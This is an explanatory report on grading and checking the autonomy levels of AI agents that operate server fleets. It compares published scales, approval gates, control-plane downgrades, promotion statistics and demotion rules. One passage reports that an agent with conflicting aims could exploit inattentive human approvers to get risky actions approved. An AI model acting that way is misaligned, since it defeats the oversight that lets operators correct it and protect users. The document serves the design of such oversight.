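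Errors in the lists also distort the figures. If 20 of the 180 registered agents stopped running long ago, only 160 are live, and the estimated total falls to 200, although coverage stays at 80 per cent. If 10 of the agents that seem to be missing from the registry are listed there under an old identifier, the overlap rises to 130 and coverage to about 87 per cent. The operator should clean up both lists before calculating.

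A single percentage can also hide gaps in coverage of the agents that matter most. Suppose 40 of the 150 agents in the scan can change machines and 110 can only read. If the registry contains 24 of the 40 and 96 of the 110, it covers 80 per cent of all the agents but only 60 per cent of those that can change machines. The operator should calculate coverage separately for each group and first look into the 16 missing agents that can change machines.

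The operator cannot calculate from these two lists how many agents are missing from both. To find out, it has to search where neither method reaches. It could pick ten teams at random, go through their workstations, scheduled jobs and bought products with them, and count how many of the agents it finds are on either list.

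## What an autonomy level measures

Once an operator has found its agents, it has to give each one an autonomy level, a grade for how much the agent does without a new human decision. People always make some decisions in advance, when they build an agent, write its instructions and switch it on, but the level depends only on those they make while the agent is working on a particular case, such as one failed server or one drain.

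Researchers and companies have published several autonomy scales, and many use similar numbers for different things. An "L3" agent may act alone on one scale, but on another it needs approval for every change. Here, L0 to L4 refer to Google's scale unless another scale is named.

### Level, capability, authority and difficulty

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It argues that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capability, which is what the agent is able to do. Agent C might be very good at choosing which cell to drain and still have to wait for an engineer's approval every time. Removing the approval step would raise its autonomy level, but giving it a better model would not.

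Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, make a similar distinction between self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to cope alone, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because a failure would have been so expensive. A large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. An autonomy level records only an agent's freedom, so an L3 in the registry is no evidence that the agent is good enough to work at L3.

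Capability can still affect the result when someone tries to measure an agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds more help in each round until its success rate reaches a threshold. The least help needed to reach the threshold determines the level, so the result depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose an agent completes 85 per cent of the tasks alone and 95 per cent when it can consult a user. With a threshold of 80 per cent it gets the highest of their five levels, but with a threshold of 90 per cent the same agent could drop two levels. This procedure seems to measure how much help an agent needs more than how often its developers require it to ask.

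An agent's authority is what it may do. Agent C may drain any of the operator's 20 cells, but only if an engineer approves each drain. Its authority covers the action and the possible targets, and its autonomy level describes the approval condition. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which sets out rules for authorising agents' actions, also separates permission to take part in an action from limits on how independently the agent can proceed.

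*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help to run online services, instead treats autonomy as a property of authority. This is mostly a difference in wording, since the survey also separates authority from capability. Separate fields for permissions and autonomy level are still useful in agent C's registry entry. If the operator built 20 more cells and let agent C drain those too, the agent's authority would double and its autonomy level would stay the same. An agent can also have a high level of autonomy but be able to do very little. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Such an agent might run all day without supervision.

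An autonomy level also doesn't measure how difficult a task is. Under the definition used here, a washing machine would get a high level for a very easy job, because it needs no human interaction during a wash cycle. The example comes from Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), who say in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* that nobody would credit the machine with a high level of autonomy for that reason. Similarly, agent B has a higher level than agent C because it restarts servers without asking, but agent C's task of choosing a cell to drain is probably harder.

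### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade an agent by which of five functions software performs and which a human performs:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Mitigate | Actuate | Self Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 – Manual | Software | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1 – Assisted | Software | Software | Human | Human | Human |
| L2 – Partial | Software | Software | Human | Software | Human |
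| L3 – High | Software | Software | Software | Software | Human |
| L4 – Full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The third column is headed "Mitigate", but the text around the table calls this function "Approval", which makes more sense because the column then shows who gives permission. Mitigating an incident means reducing its effects, and actuating a change means carrying it out. Under the printed heading, a human at L2 would be mitigating the incident while the software made the change that mitigates it.

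In the text, people do everything at L0, but the table shows monitoring as automated. The table is probably closer to normal practice, in which software raises an alert and an engineer takes over.

At L1, the agent also investigates. It might report that errors began just after a new release and suggest undoing the release, but an engineer has to approve the idea and make the change herself.

An L2 agent can make the change only after a human has explicitly approved the plan. Google says this level can serve as a temporary stage while people gain confidence in the safety checks, or as a fallback when one of those checks fails.

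At L3, the agent no longer needs approval in specific, well-defined scenarios. It detects the problem, decides what to do and does it, and often notifies people. People still handle new kinds of incidents that take several steps to resolve.

At L4, the agent handles those incidents too. It plans a series of actions, watches their effects, tries something else or undoes a change if necessary, and continues until the system is stable.

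Each step up the scale transfers one more function to software, in the order investigation, actuation, approval and self-direction. An agent can take the same actions at L2 and L3, and the only difference is that at L3 nobody has to approve them. Google regards the step from L2 to L3 as critical and wants evidence that an agent is reliable before it takes that step.

The boundary between L3 and L4 is less clear. AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, works at L2 or L3 depending on the incident. If the alert doesn't clear after a repair, the agent investigates again and works out another one. Yet the white paper lists trying an alternative after a failed repair as an L4 ability. Google may count each attempt as a separate bounded action. An organization that adopts the scale should decide how many attempts an L3 agent can make before it has to call a person.

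### Grading by the user's role or the strongest behaviour

Feng and colleagues base their scale on the user's role. They imagine asking the same agent at each level to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy.

- L1, operator: The user plans the research and does much of it. The agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report.
- L2, collaborator: The user and the agent agree on a plan, divide the work and stay in close contact. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
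- L3, consultant: The agent leads. It shows the user its plan, asks for preferences and revises its work, but the user may have no way to take over directly.
- L4, approver: The agent makes its own plan and contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, such as when it needs a password or permission for an important action.
- L5, observer: The user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

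The user in this scheme can be another AI agent. If a second agent had to approve every change by agent D, agent D would be at L4 on this scale, because it has an approver. On Google's scale it would be at L3, because no human approves its changes. Google's treatment is safer for fleet operations, because two agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake, and the approving agent would then miss it.

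Zhao and colleagues instead grade a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. At L0, it scores or ranks data that someone gives it. At L1, it is a "copilot" that finds information, summarises it and recommends a response. At L2, it chooses its own searches but can only read data. At L3, it carries out a limited action that a human has explicitly approved. At L4, it detects a problem, investigates it and carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance.

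Their L3 does not quite follow their own rule. A system at that level needs a new human decision before each action, so the most it does without one is prepare the action. Applied strictly, the rule would put it at L2. The separate level is still useful because the system has permission to change machines, and a fault in the approval step would let it use that permission without a human decision.

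Zhao and colleagues also grade a system on what it did when its developers evaluated it, not on what they intended it to do. Of the 22 language-model systems they graded, fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators and only two could make changes, both within narrow limits. The count covers only published work, and companies may run unpublished systems that are more autonomous. Still, it suggests that claims to a high level often rest on a system's design rather than on a test.

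Level names are no more reliable than the numbers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues put the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3, and in their scheme the user plays these roles.

### Agents A to D on the three scales

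The operator has to know more about how the four agents work before assigning them autonomy levels. Suppose agent A receives every alert automatically, runs a fixed set of searches and writes a summary. Agent B restarts a failed server without asking, and calls an engineer only if the server does not recover. Agent C proposes each drain and waits for a yes or no. Agent D drafts a plan for changing the configuration value, revises it after an engineer comments, and makes the change in all regions once she approves.

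| Agent | Google | User's role | Strongest behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, summarises alerts | L1 | L1 or L5 | L1 |
| B, restarts servers | L3 | L4 | L4 |
| C, drains a cell | L2 | L4 | L3 |
| D, changes configuration | L2 | L3 | L3 |

The most useful difference between the scales is in how they rate agents B and C. The scale of user roles puts both at the approver level, which includes agents that ask before an important action and agents that ask only when they are stuck. The other two scales place B and C at different levels. Whether an agent asks before an important action is the most important difference between the two for a fleet operator, because an engineer can stop a bad drain before it starts but learns of a bad restart afterwards.

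Agents C and D, by contrast, have the same level on Google's scale and on the survey's scale, because a human approves the change in both cases. The user-role scale puts agent D lower because the engineer helps to shape its plan, whereas with agent C she can only approve or reject the change. Google's levels do not capture this difference in how much thought the human contributes.

The operator has to define agent A's task before assigning the agent a level on the user-role scale. If the task is to get the fault repaired, agent A is at L1, because the engineer does nearly all the work and the agent assists her. If the task is to write a summary, agent A is at L5, because it writes the summary without her involvement.

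An unlabelled "L3" could therefore mean agent B, C or D, depending on the scale. The registry should name the scale next to the number and preferably add a sentence such as "an engineer approves each drain". None of the three scales measures scope. Agent D's change reaches every region, but of the three agents that change machines, D has the lowest level on the user-role scale and the same level as agent C on the other two.

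### Older scales for machines

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea machines from a distance. In the version that later authors usually reproduce, the scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At one of the middle levels, which has no counterpart in Google's table, the computer announces what it will do and gives the human a limited time to object. If agent C announced a drain and started it after five minutes without an objection, it would be an L3 agent under Google's text, because L2 requires explicit approval. The older scale describes this arrangement better, because an engineer who was awake and watching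 could still stop the drain.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the idea in 2000. They divided a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each function its own level. A system could then be highly automated in analysis but barely automated in action. Google's columns resemble these functions, but Google marks each cell as either human or software and summarises the row in one number.

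SAE International's standard J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises it constantly. At level 3, the system does the driving, but the driver has to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe state without a driver's help. Some legal duties depend on these levels.

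The standard pairs the level with an "operational design domain", the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A taxi that drives itself only in one city in dry weather can be at level 4, as can a shuttle that follows one route around a campus. Only level 5 has no such limits. The level applies to the driving feature in use rather than to the car, so one car may have a level 2 feature for motorways and a level 3 feature for traffic jams.

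ALFUS, a framework sponsored by the US standards institute NIST for unmanned vehicles and robots, uses three axes: independence from humans, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Huang and colleagues describe the autonomy level as a position on the first axis, with the other two providing context. The group behind the framework first called its central concept "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

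Mission complexity includes time limits, required precision and the need to coordinate with others. The environment is more complex if it changes while the machine is working, including when the machine causes the change. Agent C causes such changes because every drain raises the load on the surrounding cells.

Huang and colleagues considered combining the three scores into a weighted average but thought a single index would probably be too simple. Suppose agent B scores 8 out of 10 for human independence and 2 for each kind of complexity, while agent D scores 2 for independence and 5 for each kind of complexity. With equal weights, both average 4, so an engineer who saw only the average could not tell which agent is more independent of humans.

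### Hard cases

Suppose agent D asks an engineer to approve a 40-step plan and then carries out all 40 steps. This looks like L2 on Google's scale, because a human approved the plan before the agent changed anything. It remains L2 if the control plane accepts only the 40 steps the engineer saw, because the approval then covers every step the agent can take. But if step 12 fails and agent D replaces the remaining 28 steps, it carries out steps that nobody has approved, as an L3 or L4 agent would.

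A plan can also contain choices. If the agent must choose between two branches at ten points, there are 1,024 possible routes through the plan, and the engineer is unlikely to have considered most of them. A plan that was safe at noon may also become unsafe if it reaches its thirtieth step during the evening peak. The operator can keep agent D at L2 beyond the start of the job by making each approval expire and requiring a new one whenever the agent departs from the plan.

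Suppose agent C has proposed 300 drains and the engineers have approved every one. This could mean that agent C is always right or that nobody checks its proposals. If a later review finds that about 2 per cent of its proposals are wrong, we would expect about six of the 300 to be wrong. The chance that all 300 were right would be 0.98 to the power of 300, or about 0.2 per cent, so the engineers have almost certainly approved some bad drains.

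Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and list it as an open problem for agents with an approver. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. They also note that an agent that needs only a simple approval may carry risks similar to those of an agent that acts alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the same habit among engineers who have to review large amounts of AI-written code.

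Agent C should nevertheless stay at L2 in the registry, because the level measures whether the agent needs a human decision, not how carefully the human makes it. An engineer who notices something odd can still refuse approval. But the operator would be mistaken to treat the approval as a working safeguard when calculating how much harm the agent could do.

AI Operator is hard to describe with a single autonomy level. It works at L2 for critical operations, where a human has to accept its proposal, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. L2.5 would describe neither situation. Labeling it L2 would hide that it sometimes changes machines without asking, while labeling it L3 would wrongly suggest that it can do so in critical operations.

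It also matters who decides that an incident is minor. If the agent decides, it controls whether it needs approval, and it will act alone on any serious incident it mistakes for a minor one. Google partly avoids this by putting a separate control plane, Actus, between the agent and the machines. If AI Operator asks to act at L3 and Actus finds a raised risk score or an abnormal system state, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. The agent's level can therefore change from one request to the next, so the registry can record only the highest level Actus will accept.

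### What one number leaves out

Critics of autonomy levels think such cases show a fault in the idea itself. The best-known criticism is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force reviewed many military studies of autonomy levels, called the levels "counter-productive" and recommended that the Department of Defense abandon them.

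The task force mainly argues that a mission consists of many functions, several of which run at once. People may control some of them while software controls others, and the division can change between take-off, flight and landing. A drone can therefore be at more than one level at the same time. Sheridan's work offered terms for describing how a human and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and the task force thought later programmes had misread these as a series of goals for developers to reach. As a result, designers concentrated on adding functions to the machine and neglected the people who had to work with it, and the military needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

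Bradshaw and colleagues endorse this criticism and add to it. They argue that the scales treat different kinds of work as equivalent, that it is often unclear which of two actions is "higher", and that autonomy depends on context. A thermostat works on its own in a house, but a typical one would not work outdoors in Antarctica. Their article responds to the board's report, so it is not independent confirmation. Both documents draw mainly on experience with military and space projects and on research into how people work with machines, and neither covers agents that run servers.

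Some of the criticism clearly applies to those agents. Google's table has five functions with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, but the scale includes only five of them. Suppose an engineer diagnoses a fault and tells an agent to drain a particular cell. Software monitors and actuates, while a human investigates and approves. No row matches this, because on Google's scale investigation is automated before actuation.

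Agents can fail to fit the order of the levels in other ways. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, agents at level A2 act only after approval, those at A3 act alone within limits, and those at A4 can also delegate work to others. Agent C waits for approval, as at A2, but starts a sub-agent to read load figures, so it has part of what defines A4 without having reached A3.

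An agent may also have different autonomy levels for different tasks, which a single number can't show. Agent C can remove a cell from the load balancer and put it back, but the sample registry entry specifies only that an engineer approves each drain. If agent C could restore a cell without approval, it would be at L2 for draining and L3 for restoring. Restoring a cell isn't necessarily safer than draining it, because a cell that returns too early will send errors to users.

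The objection is weaker when an agent fits one of Google's rows, because each row has a different pattern of automated functions and you can tell from the number which ones are automated. The user-role scale lacks this advantage, as agents B and C show. The scale's purpose also matters, because the Defense Science Board was criticising levels as a guide to design, whereas an operator mainly needs them to decide who has to approve an action. Google uses its levels for both. It calls them a "maturity model" and describes a journey towards fully autonomous systems, which is close to the ladder that the board warned about.

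### Levels for a task and its conditions

The usual reply to the critics is to keep the levels but attach them to a task and its conditions, as the driving standard does. Feng and colleagues similarly propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The certificate would need renewal if the developer changed any of these. Google's definition of L3 already covers only "specific, well-defined scenarios".

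For agent B, the invented operator could write:

| Task | Conditions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a failed server | Other servers hold live copies of its data, and the cell has no open incident | L3 |
| Restart a failed server | Either condition does not hold | L2 |
| Reinstall a server's software | All conditions | L2 |
| Replace a faulty part | All conditions | L1 |

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to decide explicitly which functions belong to the human and which to the computer, and to let that division vary between the phases of a mission. A table of tasks and conditions does the same for an agent, which answers much of the board's criticism. The operator can also use the table to record, for example, that AI Operator acts alone only on minor incidents.

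Something outside the agent must be able to check the conditions. For example, the control plane can count the live copies of a server's data and look up open incidents, but it cannot check whether an incident is "minor" until the operator has defined the word, perhaps by the number of affected users. If nobody can define a condition precisely enough for software to test, the task should probably stay at L2.

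A full table takes work to maintain. An operator with 50 agents, four tasks per agent and three sets of conditions per task would have 600 levels to assign, though it can reduce the number by grading only the tasks that change machines. People will also want one figure for each agent when they sort a list. The best choice is the highest level at which the agent can change anything, which is L3 for agent B. This borrows the survey's rule of grading by the strongest behaviour. It may overstate how independently an agent usually acts, but it will not hide an agent that can act alone. An average would hide such an agent, and it would mean little anyway because, as Huang and colleagues observe, the distance from one level to the next may vary along the scale.

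The board and Bradshaw and colleagues both wanted more attention to how well the human and the machine work together, which even a careful table of levels doesn't measure. Agent C would be at L2 whether it showed the engineer a dry run with the expected load on each remaining cell or woke her at three in the morning with just the name of a cell and an "approve" button.

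## Assigning, checking and changing an agent's level

The registry should record the autonomy level at which an agent can actually act, which may differ from the level its builder intended. The two differ if the approval step exists only in the agent's instructions, or if the agent has a tool that nobody considered. An operator can find the actual level by going through the agent's tasks one at a time.

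### Finding the level

For agent C, which drains traffic from cells, the procedure has four steps:

1. List the agent's tasks, starting from its tools, its permissions and the log. Its stated purpose is too narrow, because the tool that drains a cell can also restore one.
2. For each task, find the strongest action the agent can take without a new human decision.
3. Have someone other than the builder confirm the result.
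4. Record the level, the evidence for it and a date for the next review.

Finding the strongest action requires a test, because the model may not follow a prompt that tells agent C to ask before each drain. The reviewer should use agent C's credential to request a drain, without approval, on a cell that carries no traffic. A dry run may not be enough, because a control plane might check approvals only when it makes a real change.

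If the control plane rejects the unapproved drain but accepts an unapproved request to restore a cell, agent C's headline level is L3. The operator can accept that level or make the control plane require approval for restoring too. In this example, the operator requires approval for both, so agent C stays at L2.

An agent's builder is a poor choice for the final check because builders tend to test the situations they designed for, and their team benefits if the agent needs fewer approvals. Feng and colleagues would give the job to an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company. A developer seeking one of their proposed autonomy certificates would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers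 and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

A certificate of this kind would help most with bought agents. It could not establish agent C's level, because that depends on what the operator's own control plane blocks. Unlike an engineer from another team, an outside body with only a copy of the agent cannot test that.

The registry entry should describe the test well enough for the next reviewer to repeat it. It should also name the version tested, since a result for version 14 may not hold for version 15.

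### Writing a level as a contract

"L2" tells a reader that a human approves each change, but not what the agent must check beforehand or when it must give up. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help to run networks and IT systems, propose writing each level as a contract with five parts:

C = (T, R, G, U, B)

T is the set of tools, divided into those that read, those that propose a change and those that carry one out. R is the evidence the agent must collect. G is the set of gates, which are checks that the agent cannot bypass. U covers gradual rollout, undoing a change and keeping records. B is the budget, which limits tool calls, the amount of text the model processes, time and risk.

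A contract for draining a cell might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Agent C at L2 | Agent C at L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read load figures, propose a drain, carry out an approved drain | Read load figures, propose and carry out a drain |
| Evidence | An open fault report and load figures less than 5 minutes old | The same, with load figures less than 1 minute old |
| Gates | Successful dry run, no other cell out of service, an engineer's approval | Successful dry run, no other cell out of service, regional load below 72 per cent |
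| Rollout and records | Move traffic in four stages; an engineer decides whether to reverse | Move traffic in four stages; the control plane reverses if errors rise |
| Budget | 50 tool calls and 10 minutes, then call an engineer | 30 tool calls and 5 minutes, then call an engineer |

Promoting agent C would remove the engineer's approval, so the operator has to replace it with checks that software can make. One of these is the load limit. If a region of five equal cells runs at 72 per cent of capacity and loses one cell, the other four run at 90 per cent.

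A contract also lets the reviewer check the agent's actions later, because software can compare the contract with the trace of the agent's tool calls and their results. For example, the software could find a drain that went ahead using load figures that were 20 minutes old.

Bilal and colleagues point out that a gate can check only what its designers modelled. A drain could pass every gate and still overload a cell if the load figures are wrong. A budget that limits tool calls won't stop an agent that keeps writing new plans without calling a tool, so the agent also needs a time limit.

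The contract is a proposed template, with little evidence of how well it works for agents that change things. The survey found 13 operational systems that researchers had evaluated directly, of which eight could only read and five could propose or make limited changes. No study tested the whole sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and undoing it. Bilal and colleagues did not have two people classify each study independently, so the counts may contain errors, but the lack of evidence on undoing changes is clear.

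### Google's route from L2 to L3

At Google, agents that change machines start at L2. Google promotes them for particular scenarios after sustained success on incidents for which human experts have confirmed the right answer. Building that set of answers takes much of the work.

The evidence of what engineers did during an incident is usually scattered over chat messages, notes and typed commands. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system, IRM Analyzer, that uses AI to assemble these into a timeline. Google grades the resulting test data by how reliable the answers are:

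- Bronze answers come from software that applies rough rules.
- Silver answers also come from software, but Google measures their reliability against gold answers and sets a minimum quality.
- Gold answers are ones that human experts have verified.

The grades matter because errors in the answers distort the agent's score. Suppose an agent is right in 95 per cent of incidents and the bronze answers are right in 90 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the agent will match only about 86 per cent of the answers, so its score will be too low. Shared errors can make the score too high. If the agent and the labelling software both attribute incidents to the latest release whenever there is one, they will agree even when both are wrong. Google therefore has experts review a varied sample of incidents and uses their answers to correct for such errors.

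Google collects gold answers during normal incident work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests what she did to fix it, and she accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. This saves a lot of effort, though a tired engineer might accept a suggestion that is only nearly right.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and fixed rules grade the final repair. The repair counts as correct only if it matches the gold answer exactly, including the program and version to roll back, so an agent that just recommends "rollback" gets no credit.

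Google measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's proposed repairs that are right, and recall is the share of incidents for which it finds the right repair. An agent that proposes a repair in 100 of 200 incidents and is right 98 times has a precision of 98 per cent and a recall of 49 per cent. Precision probably matters more for promotion to L3. Handing an incident to an engineer delays the repair, but a wrong repair can cause a second outage.

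Exact matching counts only the engineer's repair as correct, so an agent fails if it chooses an equally good alternative but passes if it copies a risky repair that happened to work. A test on a past incident also can't show how the machines would have reacted to a different repair.

AI Operator has reached L3 only for minor incidents and remains at L2 for critical operations. If it cannot find an incident's cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it passes the incident and its investigation so far to an engineer.

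Google has not published the success rate it required for L3 or AI Operator's error rate since then. The white paper shows one success and one failure. In the failure, the agent misdiagnosed the cause and did not fix the problem, and a grading model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. The time savings Google reports, 10 per cent and about 44 per cent, come from other tools and do not measure how often AI Operator makes a bad change. Another operator could copy Google's method but would have to choose its own required success rate.

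### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose agent C has proposed 20 drains, and a reviewer who checked each one found no mistakes. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − p) to the power of 20. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

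Agent C could therefore still fail in about 14 per cent of cases. After 300 clean runs, the same calculation gives about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation.

At 20 drains a day, agent C would need one day for the first result and 15 days for the second. Even a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean a bad drain every five days on average. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 clean runs, or 150 days. A single failure among 300 runs raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

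Google wants the rigour of the test to be proportional to the risk of the unsupervised action, so low-risk tasks need less evidence. If agent B needlessly restarts a server while other servers hold live copies of its data, little is lost, so the operator might accept a failure rate of several per cent.

A run counts as clean only if someone has checked it. Engineers' approvals are not enough, because engineers who have stopped reading the proposals will approve bad ones too.

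The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If 280 of the 300 clean drains were at quiet times and 20 were near the daily peak, the limit for peak times is still about 14 per cent. The operator could promote agent C for quiet times and keep it at L2 near the peak. The runs must also be independent. If agent B restarted 300 servers that all had the same faulty power supply, it has shown only that it can deal with one kind of fault.

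Repeated testing can also give a misleading result. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 20 successful runs out of 20. If its team can repeat the test up to five times and stop at the first pass, the chance rises to about 89 per cent. A team that tests nightly gets many such chances, so the operator should fix the number of runs and the pass mark in advance and count the failed attempts.

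### Reported results from network operations

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), of Microsoft Azure Networking, describes a system of agents that repairs network equipment at a major cloud provider. One agent classifies each incident and decides whether the system can handle it, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the repair if it failed.

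The system has its own five levels. At level 0 it suggests actions, and at level 1 it acts after a human approves. At level 2 it acts alone and a human reviews the action afterwards. At level 3 it handles approved categories of incident without human involvement, and at level 4 it can also revise its own procedures. Levels 2 and 3 would both be L3 on Google's scale, which does not depend on later review. Level 4 makes testing harder, because an agent that has rewritten its procedures may no longer behave as it did when it passed the test.

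To move up a level, an agent must do well enough on five measures for a minimum period: its success rate, the time it takes, its rate of unnecessary or wrong actions, how often the system reverses its repairs, and how often humans override it. Malik does not give the thresholds or the length of the period. The override rate becomes less informative as the level rises. At level 3 nobody reviews the agent's decisions, so there may be few overrides even if the decisions are bad. An operator using this measure would still need people to check a random sample of decisions.

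In the reported results, the system resolved over 90 per cent of well-understood kinds of incident without human intervention, taking minutes where people had taken hours. It made unneeded repairs in less than 5 per cent of cases, none of which had an effect that customers could see. No action affected more equipment than the system had predicted.

These figures are hard to assess because Malik doesn't say how many incidents there were and describes the period only as "multiple months". The 90 per cent figure covers the kinds of incident the system handles best. The 5 per cent figure counts repairs made when nothing needed repair, so it seems to leave out wrong repairs to real faults, although the promotion rule covers both kinds of mistake. A rate just under 5 per cent would mean almost 50 unneeded repairs in every 1,000.

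Malik describes the promotion and demotion rules and says that incidents moved to higher levels as the procedures matured, but does not report how many promotions or demotions there were, or how agents performed after a promotion. The paper gives some evidence that agents can repair common network faults, but it does not show that these rules promote the right agents.

### Moving an agent down

An operator can lower the level of a single request or of the agent itself. Google's execution gateway, Actus, turns a risky L3 request into an L2 request and sends it to an engineer. The agent keeps its L3 status, and its next request may go through without approval. Lowering only the request makes sense when the agent is working properly but the fleet is in an unusual state. If the agent has become unreliable, the operator should lower its level in the registry and keep it there until someone has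 found out why.

Malik's design makes such demotions automatic. If an agent fails too often in one category of incident, it drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. Frequent human overrides lead to a review.

The operator has to decide how many failures should lead to demotion. Suppose it demotes agent B after three failed restarts in a block of 100. With this rule, it would demote an agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent by chance in about 8 per cent of blocks, and an agent with a true failure rate of 5 per cent in about 88 per cent.

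A stricter rule would catch more bad agents but also demote more good ones. These mistaken demotions are usually acceptable because a demoted agent can still work with approval.

Dropping to L2 works only if an engineer has time to consider the requests. Unusual conditions are likely to trigger many downgrades at once, just when engineers are busiest. If 60 requests reach one engineer in ten minutes, she has ten seconds for each. It is better to let some requests wait. For example, a failed server whose data is safe elsewhere can usually stay out of service until morning.

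Several events should lead to a new assessment even if the agent has not failed:

- The agent gets a new model, prompt, tool or permission. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, report that new models can break an agent's workflow, and that some teams keep old models running for this reason.
- The fleet or the control plane changes. If the operator doubles the size of its cells or removes the rule against a second drain, the old evidence no longer covers what agent C can do.
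- Another deployment of the same design causes an incident.
- The people supervising the agent change, for example because the on-call team shrinks.
- The review date passes. If nobody renews an L3 level, it should fall to L2 automatically.

After a change of model, the 300 clean drains are the old version's record, and the new version should earn L3 status on its own results. The operator can run the new version on the same past cases and compare the answers, so it doesn't have to start from nothing. Feng and colleagues would similarly allow faster certificate renewal after a minor update.

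### Assigned and observed autonomy

Even a correctly assigned level may not describe how people use the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with about 750 sessions. If the operator's engineers could change agent C's approval setting in the same way, an L2 entry in the registry would soon be wrong for many of its drains.

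Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor the agent and intervene when necessary instead of approving every action. That is plausible, but not every interruption corrects a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

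Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and review code before releasing it. A drain, however, affects users' traffic immediately, so monitoring can replace approval on a fleet only where an engineer has time to stop or reverse the action before it does much harm.

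Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A human appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73 per cent is probably too high. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent), so people may be supervising least where mistakes are hardest to spot.

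Pan and colleagues studied agents from many suppliers between April and November 2025 by interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a human intervened, 68 per cent said at most 10 and 47 per cent said fewer than 5. With 60 answers, the first figure could be off by about 12 percentage points either way by chance alone. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and the researchers warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

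The interviews are more relevant to fleets. One team's SRE agent could only read production data and write bug reports for engineers. Another team's agent recommended actions that engineers then carried out. Both agents would be at L1 on Google's scale. A third team let its infrastructure agent explore freely only in an isolated test environment and checked its changes before they reached production.

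The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to its level. An agent that drains a cell on its third step without asking has a higher level than one that reads 200 logs and then asks for permission.

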